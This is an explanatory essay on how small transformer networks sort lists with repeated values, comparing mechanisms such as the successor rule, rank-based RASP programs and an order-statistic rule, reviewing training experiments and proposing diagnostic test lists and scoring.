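No published study appears to have tested a network trained only on distinct numbers on lists with repeats, though such a test would be easy. Qi and Zhong state that the successor rule does not work with duplicates, but they tested their distinct-only network only on distinct lists. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained and tested their sorting networks on distinct lists. In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, MatthewBaggins describes another one-layer network trained on non-repeating tokens. It attends to larger numbers, especially the closest ones, so it is another example of the rule, but it was not tested on repeated values.

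We have therefore derived that networks trained only on lists without repeats fail when a value repeats, but how certain this is depends on the case. The exact successor rule certainly fails. A one-layer network without positions will also certainly fail on some lists with repeats if it has to handle several lengths. For a network with positions or a second layer, failure is a prediction about what training produces.

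There is good reason to expect that prediction to hold, because the next number in a list without repeats never equals the current one. Every training example therefore penalises any probability the network gives to writing the same number again. This pushes the network away from the output that a tie requires, which is a stronger effect than a lack of examples with ties.

A trained network may fail differently from the exact rule. Qi and Zhong's network gives a higher score to another copy of the current number than to numbers six or more above it. Suppose it receives five 4s and five 12s. After the first 4, the other 4s would score higher than the 12s, so it would probably write 4 again. The remaining 4s would be correct only by accident, since nothing would make the network stop at five. Each new 4 would make another 4 more likely. The network mildly favours larger numbers at later positions,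 which might eventually produce a 12, but there is no reason to expect this at the right moment. The same network could therefore drop copies when the next value is near and add them when it is far away. Its training lists never contained gaps this wide, so an error here would not be due to the repeated values alone.

The closest available measurement comes from networks whose training data included some repeats. Awasthi and Gupta trained two-layer networks without positional encoding on lists of up to 20 numbers, drawn with replacement from 1 to 100. Most of the lists were very short, and by calculation about 85% had no repeated value. The tests included lists of 100 numbers, which contain about 63 different values on average. On such a list, the exact successor rule would leave out about 37 numbers on average and almost never sort the list correctly.

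The best of these networks also trained on a helper task, naming the number that follows a given one in sorted order. They sorted 52.4% of the lists of 100 correctly, and 92.6% after Awasthi and Gupta put many deliberate repeats in 10% of the training lists. Without the helper task, accuracy at this length stayed close to zero with or without the added repeats. The 52.4% result shows that a modest share of accidental ties in training can be enough for a network to go beyond the successor rule. The rise to 92.6% suggests that handling ties was a large part of the remaining difficulty. But the test lists were also five times longer than any in training, and no network in the comparison had trained only on lists without repeats.

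## How can a network keep track of copies?

To handle ties, a network needs more than the last value it wrote. It can use a rank for each item, a mask over the used items, the output position, or a comparison of two counts. Each method works, but they have different requirements for the network.

### Ranking with a tie-break

Weiss and colleagues wrote a sorting program in RASP that handles repeats with the same tie-break as Prasad's method. An item's target position is the number of items that this condition selects:

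```
smaller = select(keys, keys, <) or
          (select(keys, keys, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
```

For [5, 3, 5], the positions are again 1, 0 and 2. One attention layer does the counting, and a second moves each item to its position.

Attention produces averages, so the program uses a marker at the start of the sequence to turn an average into a count. A head attends equally to the marker and to the w selected items, and reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from each item. The average is 1/(1 + w), from which a feed-forward layer can compute w. For the second 5, the head attends to the marker, the first 5 and the 3, so the average is 1/3 and w is 2.

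As in Prasad's method, the invariant is that no two items share a target position, so no copy can disappear.

The RASP program compiles to two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of this size on lists of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 100, where repeats are common, and average accuracy was 99.8%. One-layer networks reached 99.0%, or 99.9% with two heads and wider vectors. Their attention was fairly uniform, which suggests that they learned a bucket sort instead. This is in effect a counting sort, in which one head tallies the tokens and each output position computes its own number from the tally. Unlike this method, the RASP program works for an alphabet of any size.

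A real attention head cannot easily implement the program's combined condition. Its score for a token is a sum, so a token that passes both tests tends to score higher than one that passes only one. This is fine when the head has to select a single token, but counting requires equal attention to every selected token. Lindner and colleagues prove that one set of scores cannot in general express "or" when the network stores the inputs to the two tests in separate parts of its vectors. Giving every pair of value and position its own dimension would solve the problem, but 100 values and 100 positions would require 10,000 dimensions.

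A trained network can come close with far fewer dimensions. Weiss and colleagues trained one with 256, using an extra loss term that pushed its attention towards the program's pattern. It learned similar attention patterns and got 99.0% of output tokens right.

Tracr avoids the combined condition by changing the keys before it compares them. The compiler's source code (DeepMind, 2022) adds a small multiple of each item's index to its key, then applies the sort for distinct keys. With a multiplier of 0.1, the keys of [5, 3, 5] become 5.0, 3.1 and 5.2. All three now differ, so counting smaller keys gives the ranks 1, 0 and 2. The network then moves the original values to those positions, which gives [3, 5, 5].

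The multiple must be small enough that it never reorders two different values. Indices run from 0 to n − 1, so the condition is

multiple × (n − 1) < smallest gap between different values

For a list of n whole numbers, the multiple must be below 1/(n − 1), so 0.1 works for up to ten items. In a list of eleven, a 4 in the last position would become 5.0 and tie with a 5 in the first.

The code multiplies each index by `min_key / max_seq_len` before adding it to the key. DeepMind describes `min_key` as the minimum key value, but it should be the smallest gap between different keys. For the list [11, 10] with a maximum length of 2, setting `min_key` to 10, the smallest key, gives adjusted keys of 11 and 15, so the sort wrongly puts 11 first. Setting it to 1, the smallest gap, gives 11 and 10.5, which sort correctly. The formula in Lindner and colleagues' appendix adds the whole index instead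 of a small multiple of it, which would turn the list [3, 2] into a tie.

This trick works only for numerical keys and needs a feed-forward step before the ranking. It also saves no dimensions in Tracr, because Tracr's attention treats every possible key as a separate category. With 100 values and 100 positions, there are still 10,000 adjusted keys.

Both ranking programs also work only if every item can attend to the whole list. When a network writes its output one token at a time, the causal mask hides later items from earlier ones. In [5, 3, 5], the count for the first 5 then leaves out the 3 that follows it, so its rank comes out as 0. The separator and the output numbers come after the whole list, but an output 5 doesn't show which input 5 it stands for. A network in this format needs another way to track its progress through the sorted list.

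### Marking items as used

In *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020), a mask kept outside the token sequence records which items the network has already output. The network performs selection sort, running once for each number it writes. Each run takes in the whole list and the mask, which has one entry per position, and a 1 makes attention ignore the item at that position. The run outputs the smallest unmasked number and a pointer to its position. A small convolutional network then combines the pointer with the old mask to produce the next mask, computing each new entry from neighbouring ones.

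On [5, 3, 5], with positions counted from 0, the procedure runs like this:

| Run | Mask | Unmasked items | Number written | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 | 5, 3, 5 | 3 | position 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 5, 5 | 5 | position 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 | 5 | 5 | position 2 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 | none | end marker | none |

The mask refers to positions instead of values, so masking one 5 leaves the other available. The invariant is the same as in selection sort, with the unmasked items as the ones left to sort. It holds as long as each run masks exactly one item and that item has the value just written.

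The pointer has to choose between identical items, though. Yan and colleagues use no positional encoding for sorting, so two unmasked 5s should receive the same attention. At test time, the method takes the single position with the most attention, which works as long as the software picks just one of the tied positions. A version that masked every position above some threshold could remove both 5s at once and lose a copy.

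Yan and colleagues trained the network on lists of up to eight integers between 0 and 255. It reached 100% accuracy on lists of 25, 50, 75 and 100 integers. A standard transformer, which they also trained with the partly sorted output at every step, fell below 10% on lists of 100. After about eight steps its attention became blurred, and it often wrote the same number repeatedly. The first network cannot use the same item twice when its mask is correct, because it can no longer attend to that item.

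Yan and colleagues do not say whether they drew the numbers with replacement, so the perfect scores may not cover ties. If they drew with replacement, a random list of 100 would contain only about 83 different values on average, and the scores would be strong evidence that the mask handles repeats. Otherwise, the lists contained no repeats and the scores have no bearing on ties.

None of the four example lists in the paper contains a repeat. Two are random lists of eight, and about 90% of such lists would have no repeats even if the values were drawn with replacement. The other two illustrate the harder lists with close values, which made up 40% of the test data. Each is a shuffled run of consecutive integers, 125 to 132 and 237 to 244. Independent draws from such a narrow range would almost always repeat a value, so at least the harder lists were probably built without repeats. The method's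 design should let it handle ties, but the published accuracy doesn't show that it does.

The main drawback is that training requires the correct result of every intermediate step. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), one reviewer objected that anyone who can supply those steps already has the algorithm and does not need a network to learn it. Another asked whether the gains came from the more detailed supervision or from the architecture. An experiment in the paper's appendix partly answers this. When Yan and colleagues supervised the attention masks of ordinary transformers, the transformers generalised worse to longer lists, so detailed supervision alone does not explain the gains.

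An ordinary transformer has no mask it can rewrite between outputs. It has to work out what it has already used from the tokens in the context, unless it can find the next number without that information.

### Finding the k-th number directly

The output position is enough to determine the next number, and Qi and Zhong found a network that uses it. They trained a network with one attention layer, one head and no feed-forward layer on lists of one to ten digits, with repeats allowed. Every position could attend to the whole list. The network predicted all the sorted digits at once, so it could not learn the successor rule, which relies on the last value written.

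It learned an order-statistic rule. Call the input numbers a₀, a₁ and so on, and count output positions from k = 0. For each possible output x, compute

score(x) = Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)x

where the sum runs over the whole input. The output at position k is the x with the highest score. For the list [2, 2, 5], the scores are:

| x | Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) | Score for k = 0 | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 |
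|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | **1** | **3** | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | −6 | −3.5 | 1.5 | **6.5** |
| 6 | −9 | −6 | 0 | 6 |

The highest scores give 2, 2 and 5, which is the correct output with both copies of 2.

When x increases by one, the second term adds k + 0.5 to the score, while the sum drops by one for every input number less than or equal to the old x. The score therefore rises as long as at most k input numbers are less than or equal to x, and falls once there are k + 1 or more. It peaks at the smallest x with at least k + 1 input numbers less than or equal to it, which is the k-th smallest number, counting from 0. Each copy of a repeated value is counted separately. Because of the extra 0.5, the change in score is never zero, so neighbouring candidates never tie.

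The output at position k is correct if at most k input numbers are smaller than it and at least k + 1 are no larger than it. This condition applies to each position separately, so an error at one position does not carry over to the next.

Qi and Zhong matched each term of the formula to the network's weights. When the head attends to a number a, its effect on the score of each possible output x rises until x reaches a and then falls, roughly linearly in both directions. This matches min(0, a − x), apart from scaling and an added multiple of x. At most positions, the head attends almost equally to all numbers from 0 to 8, so their effects add up. The 9s get less attention, but they are not needed in the sum because min(0, 9 − x) is zero for every digit x.

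The start marker supplies the other term. Attention to it makes larger outputs more likely, and this attention grows almost linearly with k. Position 0 is an exception, where the network seems to find the minimum by attending more to smaller numbers.

The rule is simple to implement and doesn't depend on the length of the list, but it needs the output position and a sum over only the input. A network that writes one number at a time would have to exclude the numbers already written from the head's sum.

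The method also requires numerical precision. At the first and last copies of a value, the correct output scores only half a point higher than a neighbouring candidate. The lead is larger in the middle of a long run of copies, so the hardest places are where the output changes from one value to the next. Attention also averages the contributions instead of adding them. This divides the lead by a number that grows with the length of the list, so long lists need larger or more precise weights.

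### Comparing two counts

A network that writes one number at a time can also keep the successor rule but first check whether the input has more copies of the last value it wrote than the output does. The construction below is derived from how attention works and does not describe any trained network.

RASP-L is enough to express it. Zhou and colleagues include a function called `sel_width` that counts the tokens a `select` operation has chosen among the current token and those before it. With `x` as the token sequence, a separator value of −1 and the other numbers at 0 or above, the program is:

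```
after = sel_width(select(x, full(x, -1), equals))
tag   = 2*x + after
n_in  = sel_width(select(tag, 2*x, equals))
n_out = sel_width(select(tag, 2*x + 1, equals))
next  = where(n_in > n_out, x, kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min'))
```

The first line gives 0 for tokens before the separator and 1 from the separator onwards. The second combines this mark with the value, so an input 5 becomes 10 and a written 5 becomes 11. The next two lines count the input copies and the written copies of the current value. The last line repeats the value if copies remain and applies the successor rule if none do. On [5, 3, 5] it runs as follows:

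| Output so far | Current token | Copies in the input | Copies written | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | separator | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3, 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | stop |

In the first row, the written copy is the separator, which the program counts like any other token. The last row needs a separate stopping rule, just as the successor program did.

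The invariant is that the output contains every copy of each value smaller than the current one, and no more copies of the current value than the input does. The program needs two layers because both counts depend on the mark. It also uses four attention operations, while the successor rule uses one.

A transformer has to approximate the two counts with an average. Layer one marks the written numbers, which are the only numbers that can attend to the separator. In layer two, a head attends equally to all copies of the current value, taking +1 from each unmarked copy and −1 from each marked one. With m copies in the input and w in the output, the result is

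signal = (m − w) / (m + w)

The signal is positive while copies remain and zero when the network should move on to the next value. This separates the two contexts that a single layer without positions cannot distinguish. The signal is 0 after [5, 5, 8] and two written 5s, and 1/2 after [5, 5, 5, 8] and one written 5.

The difficulty comes at the end of a run. When one copy remains, w is m − 1 and the signal is 1/(2m − 1), which is the smallest signal that still has to make the network continue:

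| Copies in the input (m) | Signal after the first copy | Signal with one copy left | Signal after the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0 |

If the current value gets a prediction score of 20 times the signal and the next larger value gets a fixed score of 1, the network writes the current value again only when the signal is above 0.05. This works for up to ten copies. With eleven, the network drops the last one, and with 50 it stops after 46.

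A factor larger than 20 would extend the range, but it would also amplify stray attention. If a little attention falls on larger input numbers that are not yet in the output, each adds +1 and nothing in the output cancels it. The signal after the last copy is then slightly above zero, and a large enough factor would make the network output an extra copy. A feed-forward layer could try to recover the exact difference by estimating m + w, as the RASP sort estimates its counts, and multiplying the signal by it, but it would still have to start from the same small signal.

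Qi and Zhong describe a rule that makes the same decision without counting copies of the current value. The network compares the number of input values larger than the last one written with the number of places left in the output. If the larger values would fill all the places, it writes the next larger value. If places would be left over, it writes the same value again. For [5, 3, 5], two places are left after the 3 and two numbers are larger than 3, so the next output is 5. One place is then left and no number is larger than 5, so the network writes 5 again.

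This works because the number of places left always equals the number of larger values plus the number of unwritten copies of the current value. The network needs the length of the list, which is constant in some tasks and can otherwise be calculated from the separator's position.

The difficulty of counting places depends on the length of the whole list, not the length of the run. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n input numbers, one remaining copy changes the comparison by only 1/n. In a list of 100 numbers where no value occurs more than twice, that is 0.01, while comparing copies gives a signal of 0.33. When the list consists almost entirely of one value, counting places gives the stronger signal, because 1/n is then about twice 1/(2m − 1), the signal from comparing copies of a value that occurs m times.

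## What happens when repeated values are included in training?

A transformer can keep track of copies of a value in several ways, but training rewards this only on lists that contain repeats. Such lists may be rare even when numbers are drawn with replacement.

### How often repeats occur by chance

Suppose a list has K numbers, each drawn independently and with equal probability from N possible values. The first number can be anything, the second must avoid one value, the third must avoid two, and so on. The probability that all K numbers are distinct is therefore

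P(all distinct) = (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (K − 1)/N)

If ten numbers are drawn from 0 to 50 with replacement, the probability that they are all different is (50/51) × (49/51) × … × (42/51), or about 39%. Urdshals and Urdshals used this range but excluded repeats. If they had allowed repeats, about 61% of their lists would have contained at least one. Gatmiry and colleagues allowed repeats when they trained networks to find the minimum of 16 numbers drawn from 4,096 values, but about 97% of such lists contain none.

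The number of repeats in a list matters too. On average, K draws give N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^K) different values. The remaining numbers are extra copies, and each comes directly after an equal number in the sorted list. These are the outputs that the successor rule gets wrong.

| Numbers in the list (K) | Possible values (N) | Lists with no repeat | Outputs equal to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
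| 10 | 10 | 0.04% | 35% |
| 10 | 51 | 39% | 8% |
| 20 | 100 | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 100 | 90% | 2% |
| 16 | 4,096 | 97% | 0.2% |

The last column matters for training because the loss is averaged over individual predictions. On lists like those in the bottom row, the successor rule would give the right next number about 99.8% of the time if the numbers before it were correct, so training would put little pressure on a network to replace the rule. On lists like those in the top row, the rule would be wrong at more than a third of the outputs, so a network has to learn something else.

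### Sorting ten digits

The top row is the setting of Qi and Zhong's main experiment. They trained a network to sort lists of exactly ten integers from 0 to 9. The network wrote one number at a time and had the same small one-layer design as their network for distinct numbers, with causal attention.

The first training lists contained digits drawn uniformly at random, and the network did poorly on lists with many equal numbers. It had the most trouble when the numbers were also close together, as in a list of five 0s and five 1s. Near the middle of the output, it often wrote 0 where 1 was correct, which adds a copy of 0, or 1 where 0 was correct, which drops one.

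Nearly every random list of ten digits contains a repeat, so a lack of repeats cannot explain this. But random sampling rarely produces long runs. By calculation, only about one list in 217,000 consists of exactly two different digits. Five million random lists, roughly the number in one of the shorter training runs, would include about two dozen of these, and the two digits would differ by one in only about five of them.

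Qi and Zhong therefore wrote a sampler that first chooses a set of allowed digits and then draws the whole list from that set. Two thirds of the time, it picks a probability p at random between 0 and 1 and includes each digit with probability p. Because p varies, small sets are as likely as large ones. The rest of the time, it allows all the consecutive digits between two randomly chosen ones. More than one list in ten now has at most two different digits.

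After about 9,000 batches of 1,024 such lists, the causal network sorted 98.6% of 4,000 uniformly random lists and 96.8% of 4,000 lists from the new sampler. The exact successor rule would have sorted about 0.04% of the uniformly random lists. Training with repeated values clearly taught the network to handle them, though not reliably.

Their other network for lists with repeats, the one that learned the order-statistic rule, was bidirectional, meaning every position could attend to the whole list. Its task was harder because its lists varied in length from one to ten and it had no access to earlier outputs. It still did better after only about 5,000 batches, with a loss of 0.0003 compared with 0.015 for the causal network, and it made no mistakes in the first tests. Qi and Zhong then generated a million more lists with their sampler and found two that the bidirectional network got wrong.

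They published two errors from each network:

| Network | Input | Output | Lost | Added | Not in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1, 9, 9, 9, 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | one 9 | none | 8 |
| Causal | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | one 9 | one 8 | none |
| Bidirectional | 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | one 9 | none | 5 |
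| Bidirectional | 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | one 8 | one 9 | none |

All four outputs are in order and have the right length, so each missing copy is replaced by either an extra copy of another number or a number that isn't in the list.

Each input contains exactly two different digits, and each error falls where the output changes from one to the other. Qi and Zhong say the causal network has trouble switching from 8 to 9 at the right point. They expect that training on more lists with exactly two different digits would probably remove the bidirectional network's errors.

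The order-statistic rule is weakest in exactly these places, and it can also explain the digits that were not in the input. It scores every possible digit, including absent ones, and in the first list it ranks 8 second, behind the correct 9. That list contains no 8, so a head that only copies what it attends to could not have copied one. The causal network's first error therefore suggests that it had learned at least part of the order-statistic rule.

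Two changes improved the causal network somewhat. Widening its internal vectors from 56 to 300 dimensions raised accuracy to about 99.9%. In a separate run at the original width, Qi and Zhong clipped the loss of each prediction at 0.02 to favour good overall performance over perfection. Accuracy rose to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on hard ones, though the gain on hard lists is about 12 lists in 4,000, which could easily be chance. With the wider vectors, clipping removed the few remaining errors they had found, but they were unsure whether this was a useful trick or luck.

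### Competition between two rules

Oddly, the causal network did worse even though it had more information and an easier task. Qi and Zhong attribute this to its having two rules available, the refined successor rule, which takes account of the places left in the output, and the order-statistic rule. They think the successor rule is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. The causal network would then learn that rule first, never fully abandon it, and end up with a mixture of the two. The bidirectional network has only the order-statistic rule to learn.

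The causal network's final query-key table looks like a mixture. For digits from 0 to 4, attention is spread fairly evenly, as the order-statistic rule requires. For digits from 5 to 9, part of the successor pattern remains, with more attention on larger numbers.

Their first piece of evidence is how this table changed during training. The successor pattern appeared early. Later, attention began to even out, somewhat in the rows for small digits but only a little in the rows for large ones. The hypothesis predicts this order.

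For the second, they changed the causal network so that it used the same query vector for every current number. The successor rule needs a different query for each number, because the network has to find numbers above 3 when the current number is 3, and numbers above 7 when it is 7. With the query fixed, the loss fell to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%. The attended numbers affected the prediction in the same way as in the bidirectional network, which suggests that this network had also learned the order-statistic rule.

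According to their code, the fixed query was also the same at every position. The order-statistic rule needs the output position, and the network could still use it because each position has its own vector that reaches the prediction without passing through attention.

This experiment rules out the explanation that the original network made errors because it could not represent the better solution. An attention head computes its query by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix and adding a constant vector, the bias. Setting the matrix to zero would have left the bias as a fixed query and made the original network identical to the restricted one, but training did not find this solution.

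The evidence is weaker on why training failed. The network learns better with a fixed query, which prevents its attention from depending on the current number, but this does not show that the early successor pattern held it back. The mixture may be easy to reach from many starting points, whichever rule appears first. A more direct test would train the network with a fixed query until it had learned the order-statistic rule, then lift the restriction. The order of learning would probably matter if the network kept the rule, but the early pattern would not be the main cause if it drifted back to a mixture.

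The errors could provide another test. If the leftover successor pattern causes them, they should be concentrated where the last number written is 5 or more. Of the two published causal errors, one comes after a 1 and the other after an 8. Qi and Zhong don't break down the rest.

They say that they are "not 100% sure" of the mixture. The work comes from a four-day bootcamp, and they report one result for each set-up. Gatmiry and colleagues later found that small differences in starting weights can decide which sorting mechanism a network learns, so the experiments need repeating from many different starting weights. The improvement with wider vectors suggests that the problem may be much less serious in larger networks.

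Research on other tasks has found that networks sometimes move from a rule they learned early to another one. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers learned sequences in which a fixed rule computes each number from the ones before it. Some sequences also allow a shortcut, which needs more of the earlier numbers and so cannot make the first few predictions. When the shortcut missed very few predictions, the networks learned it and struggled to learn the original rule. When it missed somewhat more, they learned the original rule after the shortcut.

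That result would fit a network that rarely sees ties, but it does not explain Qi and Zhong's. On random lists of ten digits, the plain successor rule fails at about 35% of outputs, so training put plenty of pressure on their network to change. The refined rule may have prevented that change, because it handles every tie in principle and the network lacked only the precision to apply it.

Learning about equality can also disturb a skill that a network already has. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers to compare two four-digit numbers, which were identical in 20% of the training pairs. The networks first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200, as they began to learn when to answer "equal", they got worse at comparing pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, then recovered. Qi and Zhong's causal network,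 by contrast, still had a mixed table at the end of training.

### Does a larger share of repeats help?

Qi and Zhong changed their sampler but did not measure how accuracy depends on the share of repeats. Awasthi and Gupta came closer by putting deliberate repeats in 10% of the training lists. For each of those lists, they chose a set of numbers half as large as the list was long, then drew every item from that set. By calculation, this raised the share of lists with any repeat only from about 15% to 23%. The number of copies within a list rose more. In an ordinary training list of 20 numbers, about 9% of the outputs equal the previous output, compared with about 56% in a list built this way.

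Adding repeated values to training helped only when the network also trained on the successor helper task, but sharper attention helped with or without that task. Awasthi and Gupta sharpened attention by multiplying its scores by a learned factor that grows with the logarithm of the list length. This raised accuracy from zero to 45.2% without the successor task and from 52.4% to 64.8% with it. Finding the next larger number in a long list may therefore be the first obstacle, and repeated values may become the main one once the network can do that.

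In one helper task, the network received a list made up of two repeated numbers and had to name the less frequent one. Awasthi and Gupta chose this task to give the network practice at counting, because sorting requires the right number of copies, but it made accuracy on long lists worse than using no helper task. Another task, completing a run of one repeated number, helped only slightly. They think a helper task works best when it matches the mechanism that the network already tends to learn.

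They looked inside a network trained without a helper task, and what they found offers a clue about that mechanism. After the second attention layer, the vector at a written number pointed both to that number and to the next larger one, and the final feed-forward layer then removed the written number. They showed this on a list without repeats. On a list with ties, those two numbers would be the candidates for the next output, and the network would have to keep the written number while copies of it remained. They did not report whether it does.

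The most direct test of different shares of repeated values in training is *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026). It used a restricted kind of transformer that can be converted into readable Python code after training. The networks sorted lists of one to six numbers from 0 to 4, and the researchers tested all 19,530 possible inputs. Like Qi and Zhong's bidirectional network, these networks predict all positions at once, so they could not use the successor rule.

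The best network from ordinary training scored 100% on a random test set but turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Only five of the 15,625 possible lists of six repeat one value six times, so a random test can easily miss such an error.

Lee and colleagues then made lists with many copies of one value a larger part of the training data. For each recipe, they trained five networks from different random starts and counted the inputs that each sorted wrongly:

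| Training data | Wrong inputs in each of the five networks | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random lists | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% lists with many copies | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% lists with many copies | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 45% lists with many copies | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% hard lists, with duplicate ordinary lists removed | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| 50% hard lists, with duplicate ordinary lists removed | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

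At 45%, all five networks correctly sorted the lists of six equal numbers, but they made more errors elsewhere. The average number of errors doesn't rise or fall steadily with the share, and at 30% individual networks made between 16 and 579 errors, so differences between starts matter as much as the share.

Lee and colleagues' analysis suggested that the frequently recurring difficult lists had displaced other inputs from the training data. In the last two recipes, they kept a varied set of ordinary lists and added lists with many repeated values and lists resembling earlier failures. One network trained this way sorted all 19,530 inputs correctly, but on average these networks did no better than those with ordinary training. Lee and colleagues selected the successful network from about 30 exploratory runs and do not present it as a reliable repair.

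The same approach worked much better for counting, a task in which the network labels each number with how often it occurs. One ordinary network failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, all of them with six or seven copies of one value. When high-count lists made up 45% of the training lists, all five retrained networks answered every input correctly. The original network failed partly because no training example had required the answer seven, so it had no such label to choose. The added examples supplied that label, whereas the sorting networks already had every label they needed.

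Qi and Zhong generated new lists for every batch, so their hard lists did not displace other examples from a small fixed dataset. Awasthi and Gupta trained on 160 million examples and replaced only a tenth of the sorting lists. This may be why adding repeats caused them no comparable trouble, but differences in architecture and task could also explain it. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of repeats for an ordinary causal sorting transformer while holding everything else fixed.

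## How can a test with repeated values show which invariant is missing?

Accuracy on lists with repeated values measures how often a network fails. The outputs can also show which invariant is missing, because different faults lose and add copies in different ways. To distinguish these faults, a test needs lists that isolate one tie at a time and scores that record which copies were lost.

### Building the lists

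Each test case is a pair of lists that differ in one number, such as [2, 5, 6, 8] and [2, 5, 5, 8]. Replacing the 6 with a 5 creates a tie without changing the length or the other three numbers. After the model outputs 2 and 5, the current token is 5 for both lists, but the next number should be 6 for the first list and 5 for the second. Zhao and colleagues used the same principle to test comparison, with pairs of numbers that differ in a single digit.

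The replacement also widens the last gap, which now runs from 5 to 8 instead of from 6 to 8. The list [2, 4, 5, 8] controls for this because it ends with the same gap. If a network sorts both lists that have no repeated values but fails on [2, 5, 5, 8], the wider gap does not explain the failure.

Larger sets of lists can then vary one property of the ties at a time:

| What varies | Example | What to look for |
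|---|---|---|
| Copies of one value | [1, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9] and [1, 5, 5, 5, 7, 9] | The successor rule fails at two copies, a weak comparison of counts only in longer runs |
| Number of tied values | [1, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9] and [1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 9] | The successor rule loses a copy at each tie |
| Rank of the tied value | [1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9] and [1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9] | The successor rule may pass if only the largest value repeats |
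| Distance between copies | [5, 5, 1, 9, 3, 7] and [5, 1, 9, 3, 7, 5] | Any effect shows that input order matters to the network |

It matters which value is repeated. A network that follows the successor rule, and writes the largest number again when nothing larger exists, will sort [1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9] correctly by accident. A tie on a smaller value reveals the error because the network skips the second copy.

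Rank and distance can each be varied while almost everything else stays the same, but changing the number of copies always changes something else too. In a list of fixed length, each extra copy replaces another number. If the network accepts several lengths, copies can be added without removing other numbers, but the list gets longer. Running both versions helps to separate the effect of replacing numbers from the effect of changing the length.

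Lists of only two values are the extreme case. If the output is in order and uses only those values, it can be described by the position where the network switches from the smaller value to the larger. With m copies of the smaller value, a correct sorter switches after m outputs, while the exact successor rule always switches after one. A network that compares counts imprecisely switches correctly when m is small but too early when m is larger. Only 45,990 lists of ten digits contain exactly two different digits, so a test can include them all. But these lists are very unusual in several ways at once for a network that has seen only distinct numbers, so it is better to start with one tie and add copies gradually.

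### Scoring the output

Take a network that sorts lists of five digits, with one token per digit. Given [2, 5, 5, 5, 8], it could make any of these errors:

| Output | In order? | Right length? | Same set of values? | Copies lost | Copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 5, 8, 8, 8] | yes | yes | yes | two 5s | two 8s |
| [2, 5, 5, 5, 5] | yes | yes | no, 8 is missing | one 8 | one 5 |
| [2, 5, 5, 8, 8] | yes | yes | yes | one 5 | one 8 |
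| [2, 5, 5, 6, 8] | yes | yes | no, 6 is new | one 5 | one 6 |

Checks of order and length pass all four outputs, and a check of the set of values catches only two.

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a benchmark for language models, scores order separately from faithfulness to the input. The faithfulness score, which counts each copy of a repeated value, is 1 minus the average of two fractions, the items added and the items missing, each as a share of the input's length. By this formula, [2, 5, 8, 8, 8] scores 0.6 and the other three outputs each score 0.8. All four have perfect order scores, and the three that score 0.8 also each have the right number in four of five places. A diagnosis therefore needs the losses and gains for each value as well as the totals.

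The test should also record the network's predictions both after a correct prefix and after its own earlier output. After each correct prefix of this list, the exact successor rule predicts 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8. Two of these are wrong, and each is a separate failure to repeat the 5.

When the same network continues from its own output, it makes only one such error. It writes 8 in the third place, and the last two places then depend on what it does after the largest number. The output may be [2, 5, 8, 8, 8], or only [2, 5, 8] for a program like that of Huang and colleagues, which stops there. The same fault can therefore produce outputs of different lengths. Testing with correct prefixes removes this difference, but it also hides how errors build up, so it cannot replace a test of the complete output.

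### From errors to missing invariants

The output [2, 5, 8, 8, 8] is consistent with a network that has no record of how many 5s remain. An imprecise comparison of counts is a less likely cause, because it would usually drop the last copy first. A more plausible alternative is a copy-suppressing head like the one Urdshals and Urdshals found, which makes a number less likely by attending to it. In principle, such a head could outweigh another part of the network that correctly registers the remaining 5s. If turning off the head restores the second 5, the network had that information but the head kept it from determining the output.

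In [2, 5, 5, 5, 5], the network correctly repeats the 5 but does so once too often. The successor rule with "at least" cannot be the cause, because it would keep outputting 2. The missing invariant seems to be that the output never contains more copies of a value than the input. But the network may also have found the 8 and failed to give it enough weight. By the last place, the context contains six 5s and one 8, so the 8 needs a score margin of log 6, or about 1.8, to get more attention than all the 5s together. The wide step from 5 to 8 is another possible cause, and [2, 3, 4, 5, 8] tests it without repeated values. An imprecise order-statistic rule is unlikely, because in the last place such a rule would rank 7, 9 and 6 ahead of 5.

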